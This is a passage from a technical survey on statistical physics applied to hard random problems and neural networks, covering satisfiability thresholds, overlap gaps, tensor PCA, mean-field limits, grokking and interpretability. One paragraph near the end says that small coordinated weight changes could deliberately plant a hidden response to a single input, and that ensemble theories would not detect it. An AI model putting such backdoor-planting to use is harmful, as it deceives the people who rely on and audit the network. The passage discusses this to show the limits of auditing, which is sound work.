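It remains open whether the threshold equals the 1RSB value for every $k\ge3$. In the Mézard–Parisi formula, one level of grouping is enough to show that 3-SAT formulas with density above 4.26678 are unsatisfiable. More levels might lower this bound slightly, and nobody has ruled this out for small $k$. The lower bounds on the threshold are far weaker. Before 2026 the best one for 3-SAT was about 3.52, which came from analysing up to what density a simple algorithm succeeds.

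Equality seems likely because it holds for large $k$, the experiments are consistent with it, and the 1RSB solution is stable at the threshold. But the experiments relied on extrapolation from small formulas and could not have detected a difference in the third decimal place. A stability test also cannot rule out a better solution far away, as in Mourrat and Schertzer's example. For 3-SAT, the RS threshold of 4.6 is wrong, and 4.267 is a proved upper bound that is probably also the exact value.

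## Predictions of which problems are hard to solve

Physicists and computer scientists also used clusters of solutions to predict which problems no fast algorithm can solve, and these predictions have a worse record than the ones about thresholds and free energies. A fast algorithm here is one that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Soon after the 2002 theory of random satisfiability, researchers reasoned that a search that changes a few variables at a time should get stuck if solutions lie in clusters far apart, or if most variables in a typical solution are frozen.

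### From clusters to hardness

Early evidence suggested a link between the clustering of a problem's solutions and its hardness. For large $k$, random $k$-SAT has solutions up to about $2^k\log2$ clauses per variable, but the best algorithm with a guarantee is guaranteed to find them only up to a density of order $2^k(\log k)/k$. Gamarnik (2025) recounts in *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* that two groups proved around 2005 that the solutions form clusters at high enough densities when $k\ge8$. Later work showed that clustering starts at about the density where the algorithms stop working. The same coincidence appears in the search for large independent sets, which are sets of nodes in a random graph with no links between them. Known algorithms find sets half the maximum size, which is also the size at which clustering begins. Gamarnik calls the link with hardness "purely hypothetical"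 at that stage, because nobody had shown how clusters would stop an algorithm.

Two conjectures soon followed, and *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between them. In 2007 Krzakala and colleagues conjectured that a broad class of Markov chains, which make small random changes to a configuration, can sample solutions up to the clustering transition and no further. In 2008 Dimitris Achlioptas and Amin Coja-Oghlan suggested that beyond this transition no polynomial-time algorithm can even find a solution. This is a much stronger claim because a search can return any solution, whereas a sampler must return every solution with equal probability and so nearly always returns a typical one.

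The equilibrium calculation counts solutions and describes one drawn at random. Neither conjecture follows from this alone, because predicting hardness also requires an assumption about the algorithm, for example that it moves through the space of solutions in small steps.

Gaussian elimination violates that premise. In XORSAT with three variables per equation, the solutions form distant clusters at densities between 0.818 and 0.918, but elimination still finds a solution in about $N^3$ steps. It adds equations together to remove variables and never moves from one assignment to another, so the distance between solutions does not matter. Gong and Li cite a proof that several classes of local algorithms fail beyond the clustering threshold. The prediction was right for the kind of algorithm people had in mind, but not for algorithms in general. *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap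 property* (Li and Schramm, 2024) reports that researchers mostly dismissed the example because of its algebraic structure.

### Perceptrons and rare solutions

The binary perceptron has no such structure, and its typical solutions are even more isolated. Flipping $k$ of the $N$ weights shifts the weighted sum for each pattern by about $2\sqrt k$. The sums themselves are spread over a range of about $\sqrt N$, so the shift pushes any given pattern to the wrong side with probability of order $\sqrt{k/N}$. With $\alpha N$ patterns, the chance that none of them fails is about

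$$e^{-c\sqrt{kN}}$$

for some constant $c$. There are roughly $e^{k\log(eN/k)}$ ways to choose the weights to flip. If $k=\delta N$, the exponents to compare are $c\sqrt\delta\,N$ and $\delta\log(e/\delta)\,N$. At $\delta=0.0001$ the factors $\sqrt\delta$ and $\delta\log(e/\delta)$ are 0.01 and about 0.001, and the first exponent wins by more as $\delta$ shrinks. So a typical solution has no other solution nearby, at any density.

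(This estimate ignores the fact that choosing a solution tells you something about the patterns. Gong and Li handled that by making the number of patterns random, so that the numbers of patterns excluding different sets of weight vectors become independent.)

Solutions are isolated at every density, but this does not always make them hard to find. Jeong Han Kim and James Roche proved in the 1990s that an algorithm based on majority votes succeeds below 0.005 patterns per weight. A later algorithm raised this limit to 0.1, and message-passing algorithms also find solutions in practice, though without guarantees.

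In 2015 Carlo Baldassi and colleagues proposed that the algorithms succeed by finding rare solutions with many others nearby. Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, confirmed part of this. At low density, a connected cluster of solutions stretches almost across the whole space of weight vectors, although in the symmetric version of the perceptron it contains a negligible share of the solutions. They also showed that an efficient majority algorithm finds solutions in this cluster.

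That left open whether an algorithm might sometimes find an isolated solution too. Gong, Huang and colleagues answered this for stable algorithms, whose output changes little when the patterns change slightly. Suppose that such an algorithm nearly always finds an isolated solution. Change the patterns a little and run it again. The new output is close to the old one and is also isolated, so a small region around the old output contains exactly one solution to the new problem. Now divide the region into two parts, each with a fair chance of containing a solution. Weight vectors in the region are similar, so if one of them satisfies the new patterns, the others become more likely to satisfy them as well. Sometimes, then, both parts must contain a solution, which contradicts there being exactly one. If the algorithm finds isolated solutions with probability $S$, the argument gives

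$$\frac{2S^2}{9}\le1-S,$$

so $S$ is at most about 0.842. A second theorem says that if a stable algorithm finds some solution with probability tending to 1, the probability that this solution is isolated tends to 0.

Gong and Li combined this with their own theorem for Gaussian patterns to show that the output of such an algorithm almost always lies in a set containing at most a fraction $e^{-c\sqrt N}$ of all solutions, for some constant $c$. The 1989 description of typical solutions was right, but it does not apply to the solutions that these algorithms find. It is still not known why the algorithms fail well below capacity. One possibility is that the rare connected regions disappear.

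### A signal that message passing missed

In tensor principal component analysis (tensor PCA), the prediction of hardness came from an algorithm's failure instead of from clusters. A hidden vector $x$ has $n$ entries, each +1 or −1. For every group of $p$ entries we observe their product, multiplied by a signal strength $\lambda$, plus standard Gaussian noise:

$$Y_{i_1\dots i_p}=\lambda x_{i_1}\cdots x_{i_p}+G_{i_1\dots i_p}.$$

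The task is to recover $x$. *The Kikuchi Hierarchy and Tensor PCA* (Wein, El Alaoui and Moore, 2019) describes approximate message passing (AMP), a relative of belief propagation, as the flagship algorithm of statistical physics. AMP performs as well as any method could on many problems, and researchers often took its failure as evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm would work. That inference was wrong for $p\ge3$. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

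| Method | Signal needed | With $p=3$, $n=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | $n^{(1-p)/2}$ | 0.0001 |
| Best polynomial-time methods | $n^{-p/4}$ | 0.001 |
| AMP from a random start | $n^{-1/2}$ | 0.01 |

A simpler relative of AMP, which Wein and colleagues also describe, shows where the last row comes from. For $p=3$, start with a random guess $u$ of ±1 entries and replace each entry $u_i$ by

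$$\sum_{j,k}Y_{ijk}\,u_ju_k.$$

If $u$ has overlap $m$ with $x$, the signal in this sum is $\lambda(nm)^2x_i$ and the noise is about $n$. A random guess has an overlap of about $n^{-1/2}$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about $\lambda$, and so is the overlap of the next guess. The guess improves only if $\lambda$ is well above $n^{-1/2}$, and the same condition holds for larger $p$.

Wein and colleagues traced the failure to the approximation behind the algorithm. AMP corresponds to the Bethe free energy, which tracks beliefs about single variables and pairs. This is the first in a series of approximations named after Ryoichi Kikuchi, which also track joint beliefs about larger groups and correct for counting the same variables more than once. From the later ones they derived an algorithm that estimates products of several entries of $x$ instead of the entries themselves. For $p=4$ it can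 work with pairs. Since $x_1x_2=(x_1x_2x_jx_k)(x_jx_k)$, every other pair supplies an estimate of $x_1x_2$, and the update is

$$u_{12}\leftarrow\sum_{j<k}Y_{12jk}\,u_{jk}.$$

This update is linear, so repeating it finds the leading eigenvector of a matrix whose rows and columns are indexed by pairs, and the quality of the first guess no longer matters much. Each row has about $n^2/2$ entries. The signal contributes an eigenvalue of about $\lambda n^2/2$, while the noise contributes eigenvalues of order $n$, up to a logarithmic factor. The signal therefore stands out once $\lambda$ is well above $1/n$, which is $n^{-p/4}$ for $p=4$. A final step recovers the individual entries from the estimated products.

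The same construction reaches $n^{-p/4}$ for every even $p$, and a related algorithm does so for odd $p$. Wein and colleagues describe their result as an attempt to "redeem" the physics approach, which seems fair, although other methods had already reached this threshold. They also conjectured that tracking larger groups would make the constant in front of $n^{-p/4}$ arbitrarily small while keeping the running time polynomial. *Smooth Trade-off for Tensor PCA via Sharp Bounds for Kikuchi Matrices* (2025) and *A Smooth Computational Transition in Tensor PCA* (2025) have since shown that the constant can be lowered this far in polynomial time, so the threshold is not sharp.

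Das and Schramm (October 2026), in *Averaged Annealed Markov Chains Achieve the Algorithmic Threshold for Tensor PCA*, proved that algorithms making small local changes do not need the stronger signal, although it had seemed that they did. Their algorithm uses Glauber dynamics, a Markov chain that updates one spin at a time. For odd $p$ it runs the chain at high temperature and averages the configurations it passes through. At any one moment the configuration is almost unrelated to $x$, but the signal slightly biases each spin, and the bias shows up in a long average. A second run, at a lower temperature, starts from the signs of that average. With $p=3$ and $n=10{,}000$, the second run needs a starting overlap of about 0.1 at the polynomial-time threshold, up to a constant. A random configuration has an overlap of about 0.01, but the average supplies enough. For even $p$ the algorithm averages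 products of pairs of spins instead.

Das and Schramm prove a running time of roughly $n^{3p}$ operations, compared with $n^p$ for the fastest global methods, though they think this bound reflects the limits of their proof more than those of the algorithm. The earlier conjecture that a chain at one fixed temperature fails below the local threshold remains open, and they expect changing the temperature without averaging would not be enough.

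### The overlap gap property

Some researchers responded to these failures by making narrower claims that they could prove. A problem has the overlap gap property (OGP) if no two near-optimal solutions are an intermediate distance apart. This form of the OGP covers all near-optimal solutions, whereas clustering describes most solutions.

The OGP rules out stable algorithms by a continuity argument, which Gamarnik sets out. If we redraw a random graph's possible links one at a time until the whole graph is new, a stable algorithm's output changes only slightly at each step. The final output must be far from the first, because good solutions to two independent graphs have little in common. So at some step, the output's distance from the first output must fall in the forbidden range. If the gap also holds between good solutions to different graphs along the way, two good solutions can't be that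 far apart, so the algorithm must have failed to find a good solution for at least one of the graphs.

David Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan first used the overlap gap property (OGP) to show that local algorithms cannot find independent sets larger than about 85 per cent of the maximum. Comparing several solutions later lowered this limit to 50 per cent, which matches what known algorithms achieve when the average number of links per node is large. There is a similar match for $k$-SAT with large $k$. In the symmetric perceptron, typical solutions are isolated at every density, but the OGP appears only near the density where known algorithms stop working, so it predicts hardness better than isolation does.

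The approach also gives positive results. Montanari reports that physicists expect Markov chains to fail at sampling from the SK model below $T=1$. But he also found an algorithm that gets as close as desired to the model's lowest energy. It starts at the centre of the cube of configurations and takes small steps, each at right angles to the last, along a path that Parisi's tree of states suggests. The algorithm works because the overlaps have no gaps. This was still an assumption when Gamarnik wrote about it in 2025, but Lopatto has since proved it. The overlaps do have gaps in models where spins interact in groups of four or any larger even number, and Brice Huang and Mark Sellke showed that stable algorithms stop short of the lowest energy in these models.

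According to Li and Schramm, by the early 2020s many researchers treated the OGP as plausible evidence that a problem is hard for all algorithms. Li and Schramm found the OGP in the problem of finding the shortest path between two points of a sparse random graph, which students learn to solve in introductory courses. If two near-shortest paths shared half their links, the parts they did not share would form a short loop near one of the endpoints, and such loops are rare. So near-shortest paths are almost always either identical or nearly disjoint.

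The shortest path can be found by an algorithm that, unlike Gaussian elimination, is not obviously unstable. Adding up all the possible paths of the right length gives a polynomial in the graph's links, of degree about $\log n/\log\log n$, that identifies the shortest path with probability tending to 1, and polynomials of low degree are fairly stable. The OGP proof excluded only algorithms that almost never fail, but an algorithm that fails once in a thousand runs may still be useful.

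Huang and Sellke closed much of this loophole within two months. They showed that, for many problems, if the gap is absent with probability $f(n)$, polynomials of degree well below $\log(1/f(n))$ cannot succeed even with a fixed positive probability. Their result applies to finding large independent sets. It is consistent with the result for paths, because there $f(n)$ shrinks so slowly that the bound excludes only degrees far below the one Li and Schramm used.

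The prediction also depends on how the problem is formulated. *Overlap Analysis of the Shortest Path Problem* (Koehler and Shin, 2025) considers the search for a tree containing the shortest paths from one point to every other point. Small changes to the graph can completely replace the path to a particular destination, but the tree as a whole changes gradually and has no overlap gap. The analysis correctly predicts that local search fails among paths and succeeds among trees. The failure among paths doesn't mean that finding a shortest path is hard, because the path can be read directly from the tree.

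Other tasks can still be possible when sampling is hard. In spin models with interactions among three or more spins, there is a range of temperatures where a large family of stable algorithms cannot sample from the Gibbs distribution. Schmidhuber and Zlokapa (2026), in *Polynomial-time classical algorithms for mean-field models up to the glass transition*, proved that one can compute the averages of individual spins and of products of a few spins in this range, with an error smaller than any chosen power of $1/N$. Their algorithms use the cavity method to expand around the solution for infinitely many spins, so they don't need to produce a typical configuration.

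### Typical and selected solutions

In the perceptron, people described a solution drawn at random and then applied the description to a solution an algorithm had found. But a property can hold for almost every solution and for none of those an algorithm returns. The tensor PCA error was similar, since a chain's configuration at a typical moment contains almost no information about $x$, but a suitable average of its configurations is informative. In XORSAT and shortest path, the description also applies to the solutions algorithms find, and the unsafe assumptions were about the algorithms. The solution that elimination finds in XORSAT is as isolated as any other, because flipping a given set of variables either turns every solution into another solution or does so for none of them. The unsafe assumption was that an algorithm has to move between assignments in small steps. For shortest path,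 the gap holds for all near-shortest paths, and the unsafe assumption was that every useful algorithm is stable and almost never fails.

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, also favors some lists of weights over others. Many lists may fit the training examples equally well, and which one training reaches depends on the starting weights and the step size. Gardner's calculation describes a list drawn at random from all those that fit, so even if it is exactly right, it may not describe the trained network well.

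The best evidence comes from perceptrons. *On the Atypical Solutions of the Symmetric Binary Perceptron* (2023) reviews studies in which efficient algorithms return solutions that lie in dense regions of other solutions. These regions are often called flat, because one can change many weights without causing errors. Gong and Li proved that only an exponentially small share of solutions have exponentially many neighbours within a small fixed fraction of flipped weights, so a calculation dominated by typical solutions will miss them. As of 2023, replica calculations with one level of grouping had not found these dense regions.

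Algorithms also improve when designed to favour such regions. *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026) reports that rewarding local entropy, which measures how many solutions lie nearby, lets message-passing algorithms succeed at higher constraint densities in perceptrons, $k$-SAT and graph colouring. Two-colouring of random hypergraphs is an exception.

Most of this evidence concerns message passing and related methods in very small architectures. Extending it to gradient descent in large networks is an inference, and the perceptron results do not establish that gradient descent prefers flat regions there. They do establish that the error of a random solution can differ greatly from the error of the solutions a training method finds. In the mismatched perceptron that Zecchina and Perrupato describe, poor isolated solutions far outnumber the good ones, so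 a correct calculation of a random solution's error would overestimate the error of any training method that finds the good ones.

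## Mean-field theories of wide and trained networks

The replica predictions for perceptrons concern networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. Since 2016, theorists have applied mean-field methods to deeper networks, first with random weights and then with trained ones. Most of their results describe an ensemble, meaning all the networks that some random procedure could produce. These results may not hold for a deployed network, which has one particular set of weights.

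### Signals in a random network

In a deep network, each unit multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds up the products together with a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed function $\phi$ to the total. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, calculated what happens to an input when all the weights are random. They drew the weights from a Gaussian of variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of units in a layer, and the biases from one of variance $\sigma_b^2$. If $q_l$ is the mean square of the totals in layer $l$, then in a wide network

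$$q_l=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[\phi(\sqrt{q_{l-1}}\,z)^2\big]+\sigma_b^2,$$

with $z$ a standard Gaussian.

The reason is that, with the outputs of layer $l-1$ held fixed, each total in layer $l$ is a sum of independent Gaussian weights times fixed numbers. Each total is therefore exactly Gaussian, and its variance depends only on the mean square of those outputs. The only approximation is replacing that mean square with its expected value.

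The most common choice of $\phi$ is the ReLU, which leaves positive totals alone and sets negative ones to zero. This removes half of the mean square, so

$$q_l=\frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}\,q_{l-1}+\sigma_b^2.$$

Without biases, $\sigma_w^2=2$ keeps the signal strength constant across layers. With $\sigma_w^2=1$, the strength halves at every layer and falls to about a millionth of its initial value after 20 layers. With $\sigma_w^2=3$, it grows more than 3,000-fold over the same 20 layers.

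One can also calculate how far a single network deviates from the recursion. At $\sigma_w^2=2$, a layer of $N$ ReLU units multiplies the variance by a random factor with mean 1 and variance $5/N$. With 1,000 units, the factor's standard deviation is about 7 per cent. The errors compound to about 32 per cent over 20 layers, so a network has to be much wider than it is deep for the recursion to describe it well. Errors compound less if $\phi$ is the S-shaped function $\tanh$, because $q_l$ then returns to a fixed value after a disturbance, often within four layers. Poole and colleagues simulated individual $\tanh$ networks with 1,000 units per layer and found that they closely matched the recursion.

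They also followed pairs of inputs. Once $q_l$ has settled at a value $q^*$, each layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearby inputs by

$$\chi=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}z)^2\big].$$

If $\chi<1$, the difference between nearby inputs fades with depth. If $\chi>1$, it grows, and the network is called chaotic. *Deep Information Propagation* (2016) extended the theory to gradients, the signals that training sends backwards through the same weights. It proposed that a network can be trained only if information can get through it, so a very deep network should start close to $\chi=1$.

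Mathematicians proved most of the calculation fairly quickly. Radford Neal had shown in 1994 that a random network with one hidden layer becomes a Gaussian process as its width grows, so its outputs on any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The blog post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* recounts how two groups extended this to deep networks around 2018. One let the layers become infinitely wide one after another, and the other let them all grow together, which is closer to a real network. Greg Yang then proved a general theorem, the basis of his Tensor Programs, that contains the signal-propagation results as special cases.

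The gradient calculation treats the weights in the backward pass as independent of those in the forward pass, although they are the same weights. Yang proved that this gives the right answer under certain conditions and derived corrections for when it does not. Leaving the reaction term out of the SK model, as naive mean-field theory does, is a comparable mistake, though this comparison is an inference. The proposal about which networks can be trained rests on experiments, and none of these theorems proves it.

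### Two infinite-width limits

Training changes the weights, and how much it changes them in a very wide network depends on a scaling factor. Consider a network with one hidden layer of $N$ units and output

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{N^{s}}\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x).$$

Suppose training has to change the output by about 1. If every unit contributes a coordinated change of size $\delta$, the output changes by $N\delta/N^s$. With $s=\frac12$, $\delta$ only has to be $1/\sqrt N$, so each unit hardly changes in a wide network. With $s=1$, $\delta$ has to be about 1, however wide the network.

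The choice $s=\frac12$ leads to the fixed-kernel limit. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are in terms of the network's features, and in this limit it doesn't change during training. The network starts as a draw from a Gaussian process, and training it amounts to linear regression on fixed random features. Arthur Jacot and colleagues described this in 2018 with what they called the neural tangent kernel. Because the problem is linear, theorists could prove that training converges and derive bounds on the error.

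But finite networks do learn features, and on some tasks they need far less data than the fixed kernel does. One such task is addition modulo a prime $P$, where sums wrap around to zero at $P$, like hours on a clock. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, showed that the fixed kernel gives equal weight to $(P-1)^2$ patterns, only a few of which matter. They inferred that it needs about $P^2$ examples, the whole addition table. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) similarly proved that a network trained by gradient descent cannot do well while its kernel is still nearly fixed unless it sees a constant fraction of the table.

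The choice $s=1$ leads to the mean-field limit, in which the features do change. The theory describes the network by the distribution of $(a_i,w_i)$ across its units, and around 2018 four groups showed that training moves this distribution along a deterministic path. One of the groups included Andrea Montanari, whose work on spin glasses appears throughout the earlier sections. The theory covered only one hidden layer for some years, until Yang's theorems extended it to deep networks. From these theorems he derived a rule for choosing learning rates on a small network and reusing them on a wider one. Engineers use this rule, and it is probably the field's clearest practical success.

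Dmitry Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan argue in *Mean field sequence* that it makes no sense to ask which limit describes real networks, because the theorems require widths that are enormous relative to the amount of data, and no real network is that wide. Individual mechanisms in a finite network may still resemble one limit or the other. In their view, handwritten digit recognition looks more like the fixed-kernel limit, and modular addition more like the mean-field one.

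### A theory of networks that learn modular addition

Networks that learn modular addition often show grokking, a sudden rise in test accuracy long after they have fitted the training examples. Rubin and colleagues explained grokking as a first-order phase transition, like water vapour condensing. Their network takes two numbers, $n$ and $m$. Each hidden unit adds its weight for $n$ to its weight for $m$ and squares the sum, and the network then produces a score for each possible answer.

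The theory makes several assumptions. Training adds random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to gradient descent and continues until the weights settle into a Gibbs distribution. The network is in the mean-field limit, where each hidden unit responds only to the average error that all the units leave. The training set is the entire addition table. Finally, an extra penalty on large weights, with a coefficient $\gamma$, lets the calculation treat each frequency separately. (Rubin and colleagues report similar qualitative behaviour with a more natural penalty.)

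Frequencies come in because the task looks the same if you shift all the numbers by a constant. This symmetry makes it natural to write a unit's weights as a sum of waves. Let $\Phi$ be the squared strength of one wave, which at the important points is the same for $n$ and for $m$, and let $a$ be the fraction of the target that remains unlearned. The probability of $\Phi$ is then roughly $e^{-Ps(\Phi)}$, with

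$$s(\Phi)=\Phi-ua^2\Phi^2+\frac{\gamma}{3}\Phi^3.$$

The first term comes from ordinary weight decay, the second from the benefit of reducing the error, and the third from the extra penalty. The factor $u$ grows as the noise falls. For the values Rubin and colleagues chose, including $P=401$ and 1,000 hidden units, $u=0.000643/\sigma^4$ and $\gamma=0.0001$.

At high noise the lowest point of $s$ is $\Phi=0$, and the units learn nothing about addition. As the noise falls, a second minimum appears far from $\Phi=0$ and deepens. It becomes as low as the first when $ua^2=2\sqrt{\gamma/3}\approx0.0115$, at $\Phi\approx173$. With $a=1$ this happens at $\sigma^2\approx0.236$. The point $\Phi=0$ never becomes unstable, because $s$ always increases close to it. A test of stability against small changes, like de Almeida and Thouless's, would therefore miss this transition, as it missed the one in the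 three-spin model.

The units move to the new minimum gradually, because each one that moves reduces the error, which lowers $a$ and raises the new minimum again. The two minima therefore stay level over a range of noise as more units cross over. To keep them level, $a$ must equal $\sigma^2/0.236$. The standard regression formula also gives $a=\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is proportional to the share of units that have crossed and is at most 0.06 here. The range therefore ends near $\sigma^2=0.176$. Rubin and colleagues solved the equations numerically and found that the new minimum starts to matter at about 0.227 and takes over at about 0.175, by which point $a$ has fallen to about 0.7.

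A unit at the new minimum has weights that follow a cosine, which allows it to add. Squaring $\cos A+\cos B$ produces the term $2\cos A\cos B$, which equals $\cos(A+B)+\cos(A-B)$. With $A=2\pi kn/P$ and $B=2\pi km/P$, where $k$ is the frequency, $\cos(A+B)$ depends only on $n+m$ and repeats whenever that sum increases by $P$. Andrey Gromov had already written down a solution of this kind, and Neel Nanda and colleagues had found a related one by reverse-engineering trained networks.

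### What the experiments tested

Rubin and colleagues call their results for modular addition consistent with Gromov's experiments, but those experiments did not measure the predicted noise levels of 0.227 and 0.175. Instead of modular addition, their own experiments used a target that was a linear function of 150 inputs plus a cubic correction. The theory predicts a transition for this task where a combination of data, width and noise reaches about 30.2, which corresponds to $\sigma^2=0.18$ for 3,000 examples and 700 hidden units. They trained 200 networks at each of several sizes, and a transition appeared around 0.18 and grew sharper as the networks became larger. A fixed kernel would have needed about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part.

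This is good evidence for the method, but not for the particular numbers in the modular case. It also doesn't address grokking in the usual sense, because a network trained on the whole addition table has no unseen examples to generalise to. In a separate experiment, Rubin and colleagues trained networks of 700 units on only 600 examples of the cubic task and saw the test error drop sharply after a long delay, but the equations above do not cover that case.

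*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) measured a transition in modular addition. The experiment used an ensemble of networks with $P=97$, trained on half of the table using AdamW, a standard variant of gradient descent. Test accuracy rose most steeply at epoch 145, where an epoch is one pass through the training set. The susceptibility, which in physics measures how strongly a quantity fluctuates near a transition, peaked earlier, at epoch 118. This transition occurs over training time at fixed settings, whereas the 2023 theory predicts how the final state changes with the noise, so neither result confirms or refutes the other.

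The review *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that theories of this type usually assume Gaussian statistics within a layer, which often works but "needs case-by-case analysis". In the modular case the assumption fails at the transition, so Rubin and colleagues had to replace the single Gaussian with a mixture.

Partly because such calculations are so laborious, Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, estimated only how the required amount of data scales with width and input size, rather than making exact predictions. Their starting point is that if a network with random weights resembles the target with probability $e^{-E}$, then training needs a number of examples at least roughly proportional to $E$. Since $E$ is too hard to compute, they estimate it for a few standard patterns of feature learning and take the lowest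 value. The resulting exponents agreed with known results and with experiments on two- and three-layer networks, attention heads and convolutional networks. However, the estimate no longer guarantees a minimum amount of data, because comparing patterns gives only an upper bound on $E$, and the guarantee would need a lower bound.

### Physics-based interpretability in 2026

Vaintrob and Greenspan, of the research organisation Principles of Intelligence, want interpretability researchers to use mean-field theory as a source of idealised mechanisms. They argue that every explanation of a network compares it with a simpler model, so it helps to have a stock of solved ones.

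Their experiment tested whether a trained network is self-consistent. They trained a wide network with one hidden layer on a function of two variables. Each hidden unit's two input weights give a point in the plane, and after training these points formed a clover leaf. They then froze this network and trained 2,048 new units independently, each on the error the frozen network left. Together the new units formed the same clover leaf and had a similar loss. When they repeated this with a frozen network closer to the fixed-kernel limit, the new units did not match it. The experiment is a numerical version of the cavity argument, in which a single added unit responds to the rest as a typical existing unit does.

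The result is striking, but the setting, with two inputs, one hidden layer and unlimited data, is about as favourable as possible. The background came from a trained network, so the experiment did not test whether the theory could have predicted the clover leaf beforehand. Self-consistency alone is a weak test, because the wrong replica-symmetric solution of the SK model satisfies its self-consistency equation too. Vaintrob and Greenspan expect the approach to work best for shallow mechanisms.

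Some of their claims go too far. They describe the 2023 theory as a complete account of modular addition, verified "to extremely high precision", that predicts the fraction of the data at which grokking happens. The 2023 paper reports no such verification for modular addition, and its theory of that task always uses all the data. They also write that the theory would have yielded Nanda's interpretation "for free". Perhaps it would have, but Nanda's and Gromov's solutions were both public before the theory. Deriving a known answer is weaker evidence than predicting a new one, as the cavity derivations of Parisi's formula showed.

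Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose to borrow renormalisation, which physicists use to work out which microscopic details affect behaviour at larger scales. They average over the finest details, rewrite the model in terms of what is left, and repeat. Quantities whose influence grows with each repetition are called relevant, and those whose influence shrinks can be ignored. Greenspan and colleagues see something similar in sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's activity into nameable features. A small autoencoder may find one feature for scientists, which a larger one divides into separate features for Einstein, Turing and others. They want to find the scales that a network itself uses, and then bound the effect of everything finer.

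This is a research agenda, and the worst-case guarantees in its title are a goal. Greenspan and colleagues do not claim that networks are renormalisable in the strict sense, and they do not expect there to be a single correct way of averaging. In a magnet, distance determines which details are fine-grained, but networks have no obvious equivalent of distance. A detail can also be negligible on average and still determine what the network does on a rare input, so it would be unsafe to discard it without a worst-case bound, which the agenda does not yet supply.

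*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, by Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and colleagues, makes the broadest case, arguing that a "learning mechanics" is emerging. It points to solvable models, infinite-width limits, simple empirical laws, theories of training settings such as the learning rate, and behaviour that recurs across different networks. Researchers already know a network's equations of motion, whereas in many complex systems they have to infer them from observations. They can also measure every weight and gradient, so wrong theories should be easy to catch. The intended theory would be to mechanistic interpretability what physics is to biology.

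In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, an earlier critic of that paper partly retracts the criticism. The critic now credits mean-field theory with cumulative progress and confirmed predictions, but still thinks it is far from established that any theory will explain why trained networks generalise or which features they learn, and doubts that the rule for transferring learning rates has much to do with safety. Simon and colleagues say their theory would mainly predict averages and coarse statistics, and they prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to rigorous worst-case bounds. That is a sensible choice for a science of training, but a reviewer who has to approve one network may care most about its worst case.

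### From an ensemble to one network

An ensemble theory describes a single network when the quantity of interest self-averages, as the free energy of a spin glass does. The strength of the signal in a wide random layer self-averages, but the job of a particular unit does not. The theory of modular addition gives the probability that a unit carries a wave of a given frequency, and makes every phase of that wave equally likely, but a given network has particular units with particular phases. Vaintrob and Greenspan mention in a footnote that even the algorithm differs between the mean-field solution and Nanda's network, which use variants of the trigonometric method nicknamed "pizza" and "clock" respectively. Both variants give correct sums, so you can't determine which one a network uses by measuring its accuracy.

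An ensemble description can miss a large change in how a network responds to a particular input. In a random layer of 1,000 ReLU units that feeds another layer of the same size, with $\sigma_w^2=2$ and $q=1$, a typical weight has size 0.045. Suppose each lower unit is labelled +1 if it is active on one chosen input and −1 if it is not, and each upper unit is given a random sign. Adding 0.002 times the product of the two signs to every weight raises the variance of the weights by only 0.2 per cent, so the recursion predicts almost the same behaviour as before. On an input that activates an unrelated half of the lower units, the changes mostly cancel and shift each upper unit's total input by about 0.045. On the chosen input they all add up. The average output of a lower unit is 0.4, so each total shifts by $0.002\times1{,}000\times0.4=0.8$, nearly as much as its typical size.

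Training routinely makes coordinated changes of this kind, and someone could make them deliberately to plant a hidden response to one input. The recursion misses them because it uses only the variance of the weights. Predicting the shift requires the actual weights, which cumulant propagation uses when it passes means and covariances through the layers of a given network. Ensemble theories can still suggest what to look for. Someone who knows the theory of modular addition would check a network's weights for cosines, and could then measure which frequencies and phases that network uses.

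## Heuristic estimates for a single network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to predict what a given network does by calculating from its weights, without running it on examples. Its researchers do not expect these calculations to be proofs. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposed treating them as best guesses, which anyone can revise by pointing out something the guess left out. ARC now has accurate estimates for wide, shallow networks with random weights. For trained networks with more than a few dozen weights, it has no general method that competes with running the network on examples.

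### Presuming independence

Christiano and colleagues start by asking how many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2. Proofs about this are very hard to find. According to 凤凰网's *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录* (2026), a Chinese news report from early September, the best theorem at that time was that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186. The bound had stood at 246 for twelve years before one mathematician and two AI systems improved it three times in four days.

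A number near $x$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln x$. If whether $x$ is prime were independent of whether $x+2$ is prime, both would be prime with probability about $1/\ln^2x$. Adding this up for every $x$ below 100 million gives an estimate of about 334,000 pairs. Multiplying the two probabilities is an example of the presumption of independence. In general, when nobody knows how two quantities $X$ and $Y$ are related, the default estimate of the average of $XY$ is the product of their averages.

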